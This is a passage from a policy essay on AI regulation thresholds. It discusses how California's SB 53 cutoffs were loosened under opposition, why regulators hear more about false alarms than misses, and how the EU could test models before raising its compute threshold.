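Any revision also gives companies a chance to weaken a rule for reasons unrelated to drift. While California's SB 53 was still a bill, lawmakers raised the revenue cutoff for its heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's analysis describes these changes as responses to opposition, and does not say that $100 million had become a poorer measure of danger.

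Regulators will probably face more pressure to fix a threshold's false alarms than its misses, even when everyone is sincere. A company that an outdated threshold covers unnecessarily knows what compliance costs and can complain. The people whom an overlooked model might harm usually don't know that the model exists. Regulators will hear about false alarms from companies, but will learn about most misses only if they look for them.

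The reasons given for raising the cutoff are a better guide to whether the rule is being weakened than the proposal itself, since Bengio and the study both supported an increase. France and Germany cited the burden on local firms, which would be the same whether or not the models had become safer. Erben and colleagues argued that models from earlier generations probably posed no systemic risk, and a regulator can test that claim. Before raising the European cutoff to 10²⁶, the Commission could evaluate a sample of the models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ and publish the results. If some turned out to be dangerous, it could designate those models and still exempt the others.
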